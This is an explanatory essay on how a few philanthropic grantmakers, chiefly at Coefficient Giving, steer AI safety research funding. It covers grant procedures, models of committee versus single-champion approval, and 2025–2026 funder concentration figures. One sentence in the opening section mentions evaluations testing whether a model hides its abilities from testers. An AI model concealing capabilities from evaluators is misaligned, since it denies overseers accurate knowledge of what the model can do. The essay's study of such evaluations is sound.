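# How much individual grantmakers steer AI safety research, and who holds them to account

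## Who decides which AI safety research is funded

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody gave them. AI companies and governments fund part of it. Nonprofit research groups, university labs and independent researchers rely heavily on philanthropy, where a few dozen grantmakers make most of the funding decisions. Many of them are program officers, the usual title for a funder's employee who finds, investigates and recommends grants in one field.

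In November 2025, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until that month), had three grant investigators on its technical AI safety team. The team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025, or roughly $47 million per investigator. Jake Mendel, a member of the team, gave the staffing and grant totals in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). On large grants, he often worked with a generalist colleague, who looked into matters such as the health of a grantee's board while he judged the research. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this grantmaking expected to commit over $1 billion that year across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and still named staff time as the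 main constraint.

Whether it matters who the program officer is depends on the kind of research and on how much donors, colleagues and applicants have decided before the officer makes a choice.

Evaluations measure what AI systems can do and how they behave, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. An evaluation might test whether a model can find security holes in software or hide that ability from its testers.

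Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. One hope is that researchers could catch a model deceiving its users by looking at the computation inside it, even when its output seems innocent.

Governance researchers work out the laws, company policies and international agreements that could reduce the risks from AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covers topics from liability law to the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

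### The funders

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. The couple work through Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded and whose board Tuna chairs, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with her by Stanford University's centre for the study of philanthropy (Stanford PACS). Moskovitz is also on the board, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

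Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy donors on where to give, and it also runs funds of its own.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. A panel of recommenders judges applications. Twelve people served across three separate tracks in the 2025 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

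The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collected donations and made small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total. It is now closing, and its parent organisation has announced a successor with a new team (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), an outgoing fund manager recalled that few others were making AI safety grants when the fund began, whereas several funders now run large programmes.

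The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, began making grants in 2026 for what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mainly supports academic research and has an AI safety programme.

### The path of a grant

Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants can start in two ways. In passive grantmaking, a program officer judges the proposals that arrive. In active grantmaking, the officer thinks up projects, recruits people to run them and solicits proposals.

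*What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes weaknesses in both passive and active grantmaking. Passive grantmaking favours applicants who can both spot what the field lacks and carry out the work, which are different skills. Active grantmaking takes time that officers seldom have and depends on whom they happen to know. An officer may also talk someone into applying and then have to turn that person down.

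Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by pitching ideas to researchers, encouraging applicants to be more ambitious and writing requests for proposals. A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's public call for applications on topics it describes. Writing an RFP is considered active grantmaking, whereas judging the replies is passive. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety, issued in 2025 under the organisation's old name, covered 21 research areas. Staff put a star beside their favourites and a dagger beside topics for which they would set a high bar. They acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Before she started writing her proposal, the interpretability researcher could have learned from the RFP that staff favoured practical uses of interpretability and considered designing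 a new, more transparent kind of language model a long shot.

An applicant who answers the RFP first submits a 300-word expression of interest, and staff decide whether to invite a full proposal. If an officer finds a researcher instead, the two talk and the officer decides whether to continue. If so, the officer usually writes a short note for a group of reviewers that includes the officer's manager or another senior colleague. They decide whether the idea deserves more time. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* calls this stage "strong interest". Officers often skip it for applicants who came through an open call and for renewals of about the same size. Certain senior staff also have a small pool of money for grants outside the standard approval process.

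The officer then runs the investigation. She asks what exactly the team would do, what might go wrong, and how it would use a smaller or larger grant. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time; a complex one takes four to six months. At the end, she decides whether to recommend the grant.

If she does, she writes a fuller case for her manager and senior leaders, who discuss it with her and decide. They often finish within a week or two and seldom need anything more from the applicant. They therefore know the research mainly through the officer's write-up, and would mostly have to rely on it even to dispute, say, the merits of an interpretability method. Grants also need fewer approvers than they used to. Coefficient Giving reported that by 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. The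 same update mentions an initial $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

The company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally recommends grants rather than paying them itself. The final legal decision belongs to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which checks that the grant is lawful and decides whether to pay. This body almost never changes the result. More than 99.5% of the grants that leaders had conditionally approved were paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Payment took a median of 22 days for American nonprofits in 2024 and 76 days for universities abroad.

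Once the money has arrived, the officer becomes the grantee's main contact. Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports by default. The officer commonly gets in touch every six months or so, and grantees must contact her if they want to make significant changes to the budget or the work, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation requires annual reports from some grantees to meet its legal duties, but Coefficient Giving's staff typically never see them and advise grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. When the grant nears its end, an eligible grantee goes through another investigation, which gives more weight to what the team has done since the first one.

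### Projects, people and processes

Other funders divide the work differently. In *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), Holden Karnofsky described three ways for a donor to delegate, using a grant for research into new malaria treatments as his example. He and Tuna signed off on Open Philanthropy's grants together that year.

In a project-based approach, the program officer finds a malaria project and presents it to the donor or board, who judge for themselves whether it is likely to succeed. In a people-based approach, the donor chooses an officer she trusts and funds the malaria research that the officer recommends, perhaps without knowing the details. In a process-based approach, the funder sets the criteria in advance, has several reviewers score each malaria proposal, and combines the scores by a fixed rule. The US National Institutes of Health often uses this approach.

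Karnofsky thought the people-based approach was ideal for Open Philanthropy, with enough questioning of individual projects to check that its trust in people was well placed. The officer described above still has to persuade someone, but that person relies heavily on her.

Real funders mix the three approaches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) follows a set process in which software combines the recommenders' evaluations, but it has let its funders decide how far to defer to each recommender, and in at least one round they could also adjust the final amounts. The procedure therefore still relies a good deal on trust in particular people.

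Officers face the same choice with their grantees. An officer who funds a lab's director and lets her set the agenda has made a people-based grant and given her much of the officer's own influence.

### What steering means

A program officer steers research when her choices lead researchers to do different work than they would have done under another grantmaker. The size of a grant is a poor measure of this influence. Renewing a $20 million grant doesn't steer research if any competent officer would have renewed it, but a $50,000 grant to a project that only one officer would have noticed might start a new line of work.

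The comparison has to be with a specific person, and in AI safety it is often unclear who that would be. When Mendel received his job offer, he learned that the organisation had no other candidate left if he declined, so the realistic alternative to him was a vacancy. A colleague commented under Mendel's post that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas less well. That may well be right, but it combines two effects. Another interpretability specialist might have raised the number of grants just as much, but whether that specialist would have picked the same projects depends on taste, meaning a grantmaker's judgment of which questions and people are promising when no agreed measure settles it. Comparing Mendel with a vacancy cannot separate the effect of his taste from the effect of his capacity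 to get through more proposals.

An officer can also easily get credit for what somebody else did. If a funder's spending on interpretability doubles in a year, the total alone isn't enough to tell why. The officer may have changed her mind about the field, or the donor may have doubled the budget. The organisation may have hired more staff or lowered its funding bar, which is the estimated value a grant must reach for the funder to approve it. Interpretability researchers may also have sent in more and better proposals.

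All four kinds of influence are real:

- Donors can announce what they want. Tallinn gave written guidance on his priorities for the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tuna describes her own practice as investing in expert grantmakers and trusting their judgment.
- Organisations decide how staff spend their time. In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance RFP so that more of its staff could look for gaps in the field themselves. That removed one route to funding for governance researchers, whichever officer would have read their applications.
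- Officers have wide room within those limits. In a 2025 job notice, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, the team expected to rely on grantmakers' own views of individual grants and "often about entire research agendas".
- Researchers decide what to propose. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, complained in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see.

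These are hard to separate in practice. Tuna and Moskovitz are both donors and board members, and an officer who writes a request for proposals changes what researchers propose.

### Accountable to whom, and for what

Accountability means having to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose a consequence. The claim that grantmakers are accountable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom, for what, and what happens if their explanation is poor.

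A program officer at Coefficient Giving answers to her manager and the other approvers for the grants she proposes. They can refuse a grant and trust her less the next time. Her refusals get less scrutiny. According to Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an early account of the procedure at Open Philanthropy, the officer decided whether to pursue an opportunity at all, and the current procedure likewise provides for sign-off when an officer wants to go ahead. A manager can ask about a proposal that an officer dropped, but only if the manager knows about it.

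Officers must also disclose ties such as close friendships, romantic partners and former employers under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*. The legal team can bring in an independent reviewer or take an officer off a grant. This is a check on favouritism, so it would not catch an officer who has no such ties but has poor taste in interpretability research.

Donors answer to fewer people still. Tuna points out that governments must justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer such constraints. She considers this an advantage because donors can fund unproven research that may take decades to succeed. But it also means that neither voters nor the market can remove a donor who chooses badly.

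Applicants and grantees have little power to hold the officer accountable. They can report a breach of ethical or professional standards through EthicsPoint, an independent service that passes complaints to staff who were not involved, but misjudging a research proposal is not a breach of ethics. Grantees have to explain their progress to the officer, who can decline to recommend a renewal.

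## The case for trusting one person's judgment, and its limits

In 2016 and 2017, Karnofsky argued for relying on program officers' judgment. His argument starts from what he called hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most of its grants may fail, because it expects a few great successes to make up for the failures.

### From unequal returns to individual authority

Suppose one grant of $1 million is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while another of the same size has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky considered the two equally good, since both prevent 500 deaths on average, and he was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He thought the history of philanthropy supported such gambles, because one very large success could make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to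 the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was, by one account, the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

These examples show that huge successes happen, but not how often, because Karnofsky picked them for having succeeded. He admitted he knew too little about the donors behind past hits to say much about how to find the next one.

He also expected the best grants to look wrong to most people who assess them. An idea with strong evidence and expert support has probably found a funder already. An exceptional opportunity that is still unfunded is therefore likely to lack evidence, contradict some experts or take a lot of background knowledge to appreciate.

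Research on peer review gives this some support. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Few applications clear a high bar, so two reviewers are more likely to agree on a rejection by chance alone, which explains part of the gap.

Even if good proposals often divide reviewers, disagreement may not be a useful sign of quality. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Applications with better average scores led to more highly cited work, but the amount of disagreement did not predict citations. The sample is small for detecting rare hits, and it excludes rejected proposals, where Karnofsky would expect to find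 the overlooked ones.

Karnofsky also argued that program officers usually know more about a field than the donor or board they have to persuade. He had often seen officers at other funders recommend the grants they could easily justify, rather than the ones they thought best. He worried that staff at Open Philanthropy might likewise avoid a grant because it would be hard to defend in public, so he had other staff write the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Blame can add to the pressure to make choices that are easy to defend. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models a committee whose members lose esteem if they vote for an innovation that fails, as advisers to the US drug regulator might after backing a drug that proves fatal. In the model, large committees can become too cautious.

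Karnofsky concluded that the person who knows most about a field should largely decide what the funder does in it. He hoped Chloe Cockburn would determine Open Philanthropy's grants on criminal justice reform and Lewis Bollard its grants on farm animal welfare, each taking advice but deciding how to use it. He expected compromise among many people to produce defensible grants but very few extraordinary ones. He also had little hope for formal scoring, because applicants learn to write for the criteria and a rigid process can't support a proposal its designers didn't anticipate.

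### The dangers Karnofsky saw

This approach depends on choosing the right officer, and Karnofsky knew no quick and reliable way to do that. Open Philanthropy's hiring experience had suggested that the only good test was to work with someone for a long time. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) describes a related problem. When fewer people control appointments, the quality of the managers they appoint varies more over time, partly because one very capable person at the top strongly affects who comes next. A research field that relies on one funder's hiring runs the same risk.

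An officer with wide discretion may also favour people she knows. Karnofsky acknowledged that some of his own friends and housemates shared his interest in effective giving. He rejected a general rule that friends must stay out of decisions, because it would have excluded some of the people whose judgment he valued most. Instead, he wanted staff to disclose their ties, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no connection to the grant.

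Trusting impressive people can also lead a funder back to the conventional choices it hoped to avoid, because people who impress everyone have usually already succeeded, often in popular fields.

Good and bad hits-based funders look much the same from outside, and this is the hardest danger to guard against. Both back strange ideas on thin evidence, with encouragement mainly from people who think as they do. Karnofsky accepted that a funder who looks overconfident and underinformed runs some real risk of being so. He thought one could still tell good funders from bad by whether they admit uncertainty, study objections and deal honestly with people, but a funder can do all of this and still have poor judgment about what to fund.

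### Three reviewers and an odd proposal

Karnofsky's argument combines the question of whether an officer should need other people's agreement to make a grant with the separate question of how many officers should be free to make grants without it.

In a simple model, unusual proposals are either excellent or bad. Each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of backing an excellent one and a 10% chance of backing a bad one. The funder could rely on one reviewer, require two votes out of three, or let any one of three reviewers approve a grant.

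The chance that a majority funds an excellent proposal is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 (exactly two votes) plus 0.3³ (all three), or 21.6%. If any one reviewer can approve it, it fails only when all three turn it down, so its chance of funding is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. The table gives the results for both kinds of proposal. Its last two columns assume that the three reviewers react identically to half of all proposals, as if they were one judge, and judge the other half independently.

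| Rule | Excellent, independent reviewers | Bad, independent reviewers | Excellent, alike half the time | Bad, alike half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 25.8% | 6.4% |
| Any one of three | 65.7% | 27.1% | 47.9% | 18.6% |

If 10 of 100 of these proposals are excellent, one reviewer funds on average 3 excellent proposals and 9 bad ones. If any one of three independent reviewers can approve a proposal, the averages rise to 6.6 excellent and 24.4 bad. The change is worthwhile if the gain from an excellent grant is more than about 4.3 times the loss from a bad one, and a hits-based funder expects a far larger ratio.

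Karnofsky's premises therefore support letting individual grantmakers approve grants without first persuading their colleagues, but not relying on a single grantmaker, who would miss seven out of ten excellent proposals. Karnofsky wrote that he preferred a world where individuals pursue ideas that excite them over one where everybody has to agree beforehand, and such a world would have many decision-makers.

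The result depends on having money to spare. If any one reviewer can approve a proposal, the funder makes 31 grants, compared with 12 under a single judge. If it can afford only 12 and picks them at random from the 31, it will fund about 2.5 excellent proposals, fewer than the single judge would. If it instead funds the proposals with two or three backers first and fills the remaining places from those with one, it will fund about 3.4 excellent proposals.

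Having one officer read each proposal also lets the same staff review more of them. Three officers who each read all 100 proposals could instead divide 300 among themselves and find 9 excellent ones for the same effort. That only works if another 200 proposals of the same quality exist, and Muehlhauser's complaint about the shortage of promising applications suggests that in AI safety they often don't.

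If the reviewers always think alike, all three rules fund 30% of excellent proposals and 10% of bad ones, and the extra reviewers add nothing. Ordinary peer reviewers are far from thinking alike. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, though most of the effects they measured were small. AI safety grantmakers may have more in common than those reviewers do. Many belong to the same small professional circles, and a second officer who learned the field from the first one's friends adds much less than the table's middle columns suggest.

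### Committees and champions

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares a hierarchy, where a project must pass two evaluators in turn, with a polyarchy, where a project that one evaluator rejects can still go to another. If each evaluator accepts a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*), so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

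With the reviewers from the example, a two-person hierarchy, where both must approve a proposal, would fund 9% of excellent proposals and 1% of bad ones. A two-person polyarchy, where either can approve it alone, would fund 51% and 19%. If one proposal in ten is excellent, the polyarchy does better under Sah and Stiglitz's formula once an excellent grant gains more than about 3.9 times what a bad one loses.

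Coefficient Giving usually has a lead investigator and one other person who signs off, which is formally a hierarchy. If the approver judged every proposal afresh, this hierarchy would be very conservative. If the approver always deferred, the organisation would fund exactly what the investigator liked, 30% of the excellent proposals and 10% of the bad ones. Odd proposals would then need only one person's approval, but any that the investigator rejected would not get a second review.

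In a later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) examined how many votes a committee should require to approve a project. They showed that the best threshold tends to be below a majority if reviewers are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, and if funding projects at random from the pool would be worthwhile on average. When both conditions are reversed, the committee should require more than a majority. The reviewers in the example easily meet the first condition. Whether AI safety proposals meet the second depends on how much good a successful grant does and how much damage a bad one can do.

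Some venture capital firms let a single partner approve an investment. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues surveyed 55 of the largest firms investing in American startups and received 35 replies (*Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, 2020). For the earliest investments, 60% of the firms let one partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone vetoed the investment. For somewhat later investments, the share that let one partner decide alone fell to 20%. The firms said they used this "champion" rule to catch outliers, according to *Catching outliers*, the version of the paper that *The Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024.

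Malenko and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a project's value is the sum of many features, such as its technology, its team and its market. Each partner can assess one of them. When extreme values are common enough, an enormous total nearly always comes from a single feature, with the others mediocre. One partner sees something extraordinary and the rest see nothing special, so a majority vote would reject the project. When extreme values are rare, a great project is usually good in several ways, and ordinary voting works better.

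They then calculated the chance that a fund with five partners and 25 investments would have at least one that returned more than ten times its cost. It was 55.7% under the champion rule, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if all five partners had to agree. They warned that the example exaggerates the champion rule's advantage because it assumes that the partners' information is independent. The five partners could also see only 5 of 20 relevant features, so even a champion would miss a project whose one great strength nobody at the firm could assess.

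The model adds features together, so it transfers poorly to AI safety research that needs several things at once to succeed. For example, an interpretability method might work brilliantly but take so much computing power that no AI company will use it, and its brilliance doesn't make up for that. In such cases, a colleague who sees a fatal weakness may know more than the champion. Basic research fits the model better, because other researchers can develop a strong idea even if the original plan was poor.

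Malenko and colleagues also found that the champion rule loses its advantage when partners care too much about their pet projects. Each partner then pushes through weak investments, and a rule that requires more agreement does better. Karnofsky's worry about relationships is a version of the same problem.

People also vote differently when the rule changes. Piezunka and Schilke's *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* reports that partners at the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson became much less willing to vote yes when the firm began to let one vote trigger an investment. The same thing happened in experiments where participants played partners in a venture firm. If greater care cut each reviewer's chance of backing an excellent proposal from 30% to 20%, and a bad one from 10% to 5%, three independent reviewers under this rule would fund 49% of the excellent proposals and 14%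 of the bad ones. Both shares are lower than they would be if the reviewers voted as before, but the three would still fund far more of the excellent proposals than a single judge would.

The evidence from real investment records is mixed. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, used the internal scores of an American startup accelerator with more than 7,000 applicants. They compared 48 startups that the accelerator chose by average score with 63 that it would have chosen instead by highest single score. The 48 were less likely to go out of business and raised money more often, but there was some evidence that the 63 included more of the biggest successes. The comparison is biased against choosing by highest score because the accelerator invested only in the 48, so its money and training may explain part of the difference in survival.

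The same records show that judges who scored written applications alone gave 8–11% higher scores to startups whose founders shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling. The preference disappeared once judges had interviewed the founders together and discussed them, even though each judge still submitted a separate score. An officer can therefore keep the final decision and still gain from hearing her colleagues first. But discussion may also bring the colleagues' views closer together, and the champion rule works best when those views differ.

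Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, provide the strongest formal support for letting one expert decide, provided each project reliably reaches the right expert. They simulated three judges choosing 10 or 30 projects out of 100, where each judge was more accurate on projects close to her expertise. Giving each project to the best-qualified judge worked best when the three covered a wide enough range of subjects. Relying on one generalist for everything was almost always worse than combining several opinions. With a budget for only 10 projects, the advantage of delegating mostly vanished once about 13% of projects went to the wrong expert. The simulation contains no extreme outliers, so it can't settle the argument about hits. The condition may be hard to meet in a young field, where it may be unclear who the right expert is for a new kind of proposal.

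### Whether the argument holds for AI safety

A venture capitalist eventually finds out what her shares are worth, but AI safety grantmakers have no comparable measure of success. If every large AI company adopts an evaluation, we can see that it is popular, but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely. Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI, which Karnofsky discussed with 80,000 Hours (2018), is even harder to judge, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed without it. The interview also covered how hard it is for philanthropists to get honest feedback. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to answer that question and offered $1,500 to have it done.

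Even a perfect count of hits would say little about one officer's skill. If a skilled officer makes 20 grants, each with a 5% chance of becoming a hit, she has a 36% chance of having no hits. An officer whose grants each have a 2.5% chance has a 60% chance of the same result. A funder that waits for results before judging its officers could easily dismiss the better officer and promote someone who was luckier.

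Karnofsky would probably reply that a funder can judge an officer's reasoning long before it can judge her results. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), he said senior staff should ask the people they had hired tough questions and assess how their grants were doing. He also wanted senior staff to understand and be excited about at least half of each officer's grants. These checks would catch an officer who reasons badly or hasn't researched her grants. They are much weaker at testing her taste in unusual grants, which are the reason for giving her discretion. To trust her on those, senior staff have to assume that the good judgment she shows on grants they understand carries over.

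The case for tolerating failure also depends on a failed grant wasting little more than money. But some AI safety grants could do harm. A researcher might publish a method that makes models more dangerous, or a clumsy political campaign might turn lawmakers against regulation. Malenko and colleagues show that their result reverses when the extreme outcomes are disasters. Unanimity then becomes the safest rule, because a single partner who sees the danger can stop the project.

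Adding independent funders makes this problem worse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can launch a project alone. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. In one example, the project is harmful and each person's estimate is off by about as much as the harm. One person would launch it 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%. They recommend that each person allow for the possibility that everybody else has already decided against the project.

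Karnofsky has a good answer here, because his proposal limits an officer's freedom. He advised funders to consider a grant's worst plausible outcome, and he was willing to defer completely to an officer only when the risks were manageable. In practice, one officer could approve most grants, while a colleague could veto those that might do harm. Someone other than the officer has to decide which grants those are, since a person enthusiastic about a grant is badly placed to notice its dangers. The colleague should be able to veto a grant only for risk of harm. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block a project, so a general veto would stop too many good grants.

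Finally, a polyarchy works only if rejected applicants can turn to another funder. Several other funders support AI safety research, but an applicant benefits only if one of them covers her topic, can afford a grant of the size she needs and judges the proposal independently. Karnofsky's own advice makes independent judgment less likely. He warned that a funder who supports what another has declined may be overlooking good reasons for the refusal. If every funder follows that advice, a single refusal can be enough to keep a proposal from being funded.

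A well-informed funder's refusal is only weak evidence against an odd proposal, though Karnofsky would probably say that ignoring it would be foolish. In the worked example, a proposal has a 10% chance of being excellent before anyone reads it. One reviewer's refusal lowers that chance only to about 8%, because the reviewer rejects most excellent proposals too. A second funder who learns of the refusal therefore has almost as much reason to read the proposal as the first one did.

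## What grant records show about concentration

A second funder can help a rejected applicant only if it has money to give. The most complete recent count of AI safety funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects that applicants describe in public, and it includes itself in the list.

Several of the 13 funders on the list are small or new. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, mainly for work in Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, lets several donors share a panel of part-time evaluators. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) fills urgent gaps and has about one employee. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants at scale in 2026,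 and the German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund that September.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
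| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF in 2025) | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total ($409 million of $566 million) and 54% of the 2026 total ($1 billion of $1.85 billion). Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 funders in 2025 and would have 3.0 in 2026.

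An applicant without contacts has far fewer funders to approach. The six that take general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total, and nearly half of that $142 million comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Coefficient Giving usually finds grants to make through its own research, though it takes applications in a few areas, such as training programmes and events, and in September it opened a call for people who want to found new organisations.

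Concentration looks very different when measured by number of grants instead of dollars. Manifund found about 1,250 grants by BlueDot in the first ten months of 2026, most of them for a few thousand dollars. Coefficient Giving's public lists, which were incomplete, showed 88 for the same year. If small early grants decide who enters the field, BlueDot's staff may have more influence than their 1% of the money suggests. BlueDot in turn depends on Coefficient Giving, which gave it $25.6 million over three years and transferred its own career grants programme to BlueDot in September.

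### How far to trust the shares

The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving could be too high or too low. Manifund calculated it by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public lists, which show $324 million from its fund for AI work and $85 million from a fund that covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Leaving out the second fund lowers the share to 67%.

The lists also omit some grants. Coefficient Giving's public database generally leaves out grants that staff advise on for donors other than Good Ventures, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* by its chief executive, Berger (2025). Across all causes, those donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024, and more than $200 million of just over $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Neither document gives the amount for AI alone. The database also lacks the organisation's largest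 AI safety grant so far, $160 million in 2026 for a new alignment research group called Resolution.

The expected totals for 2026 are much less certain. Coefficient Giving's share would fall because the other funders' combined giving would grow more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of that, but by November it had published no list of AI safety grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

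The $200 million figure for Longview is a target from a job notice that Longview has since taken down. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July, instead used a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million in half a year. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year and lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 50%. Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to more than double.

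Some money also appears under one funder's name when another donor paid. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF's panel recommended in its main 2026 round, and he offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. If Good Ventures supplies all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, these sums raise the share that Moskovitz and Tuna fund to about 56%. But SFF's recommenders chose how to spend the $29 million, so Coefficient Giving's officers gained no extra say from it. Paying and choosing were also separate in a programme outside the table, which FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant to fund researchers whom experts had nominated.

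Funders with separate money can share people. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of AISTOF sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The same person may therefore judge an applicant's proposals to both funders in either pair.

Todd (2024) estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures provided more than 50% of philanthropic AI safety funding. He had just served as a recommender for SFF. He also guessed that organisations in the fields Good Ventures had stopped funding had access to only about 25% of the philanthropic money. If Good Ventures was the only funder closed to them, its share was closer to 75%, near the 72% for 2025.

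Todd added that organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it. He didn't publish any budgets showing this, but it fits the other numbers. Suppose Good Ventures provides 72% of the field's money, and organisations that receive 10% of the field's money get none of it from Good Ventures. The remaining organisations then get 72/90, or 80%, of their income from Good Ventures on average. An organisation's dependence on a donor can therefore be higher than the donor's share of the field.

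### Dollars per grantmaker

Published totals for Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team vary. For 2024, Mendel and the team's job notice reported $40 million, Berger reported roughly $50 million, and the chief executive's later letter reported $46 million. For 2025, the job notice reported more than $130 million and Mendel more than $140 million, but both figures were November estimates of the full-year total. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS, lists more than $150 million. The chief executive's letter, written after the year ended, reports $157 million across more than 200 grants.

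The timing explains the 2025 figures. Nobody has explained the spread for 2024, which could come from different views of when a grant counts as made or which projects count as technical research. The safest comparison is between the two figures in the letter, where the team's grants grew from $46 million to $157 million, a 3.4-fold increase.

Mendel reported that the team's headcount also tripled, so money per investigator may barely have changed. The growth in both budget and staff fits the view that a shortage of grantmakers had been holding back spending, but two years of data from one team aren't enough to prove it. Berger thought the team had spent too slowly in 2024, and blamed both the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants.

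The final total works out to about $52 million for each of the three investigators in 2025. This understates their load because some of them joined during the year. If the team averaged two investigators over the year, each handled about $79 million per full year of work.

Giving across the wider AI programme grew more slowly in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, up from $168 million in 2024. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone.

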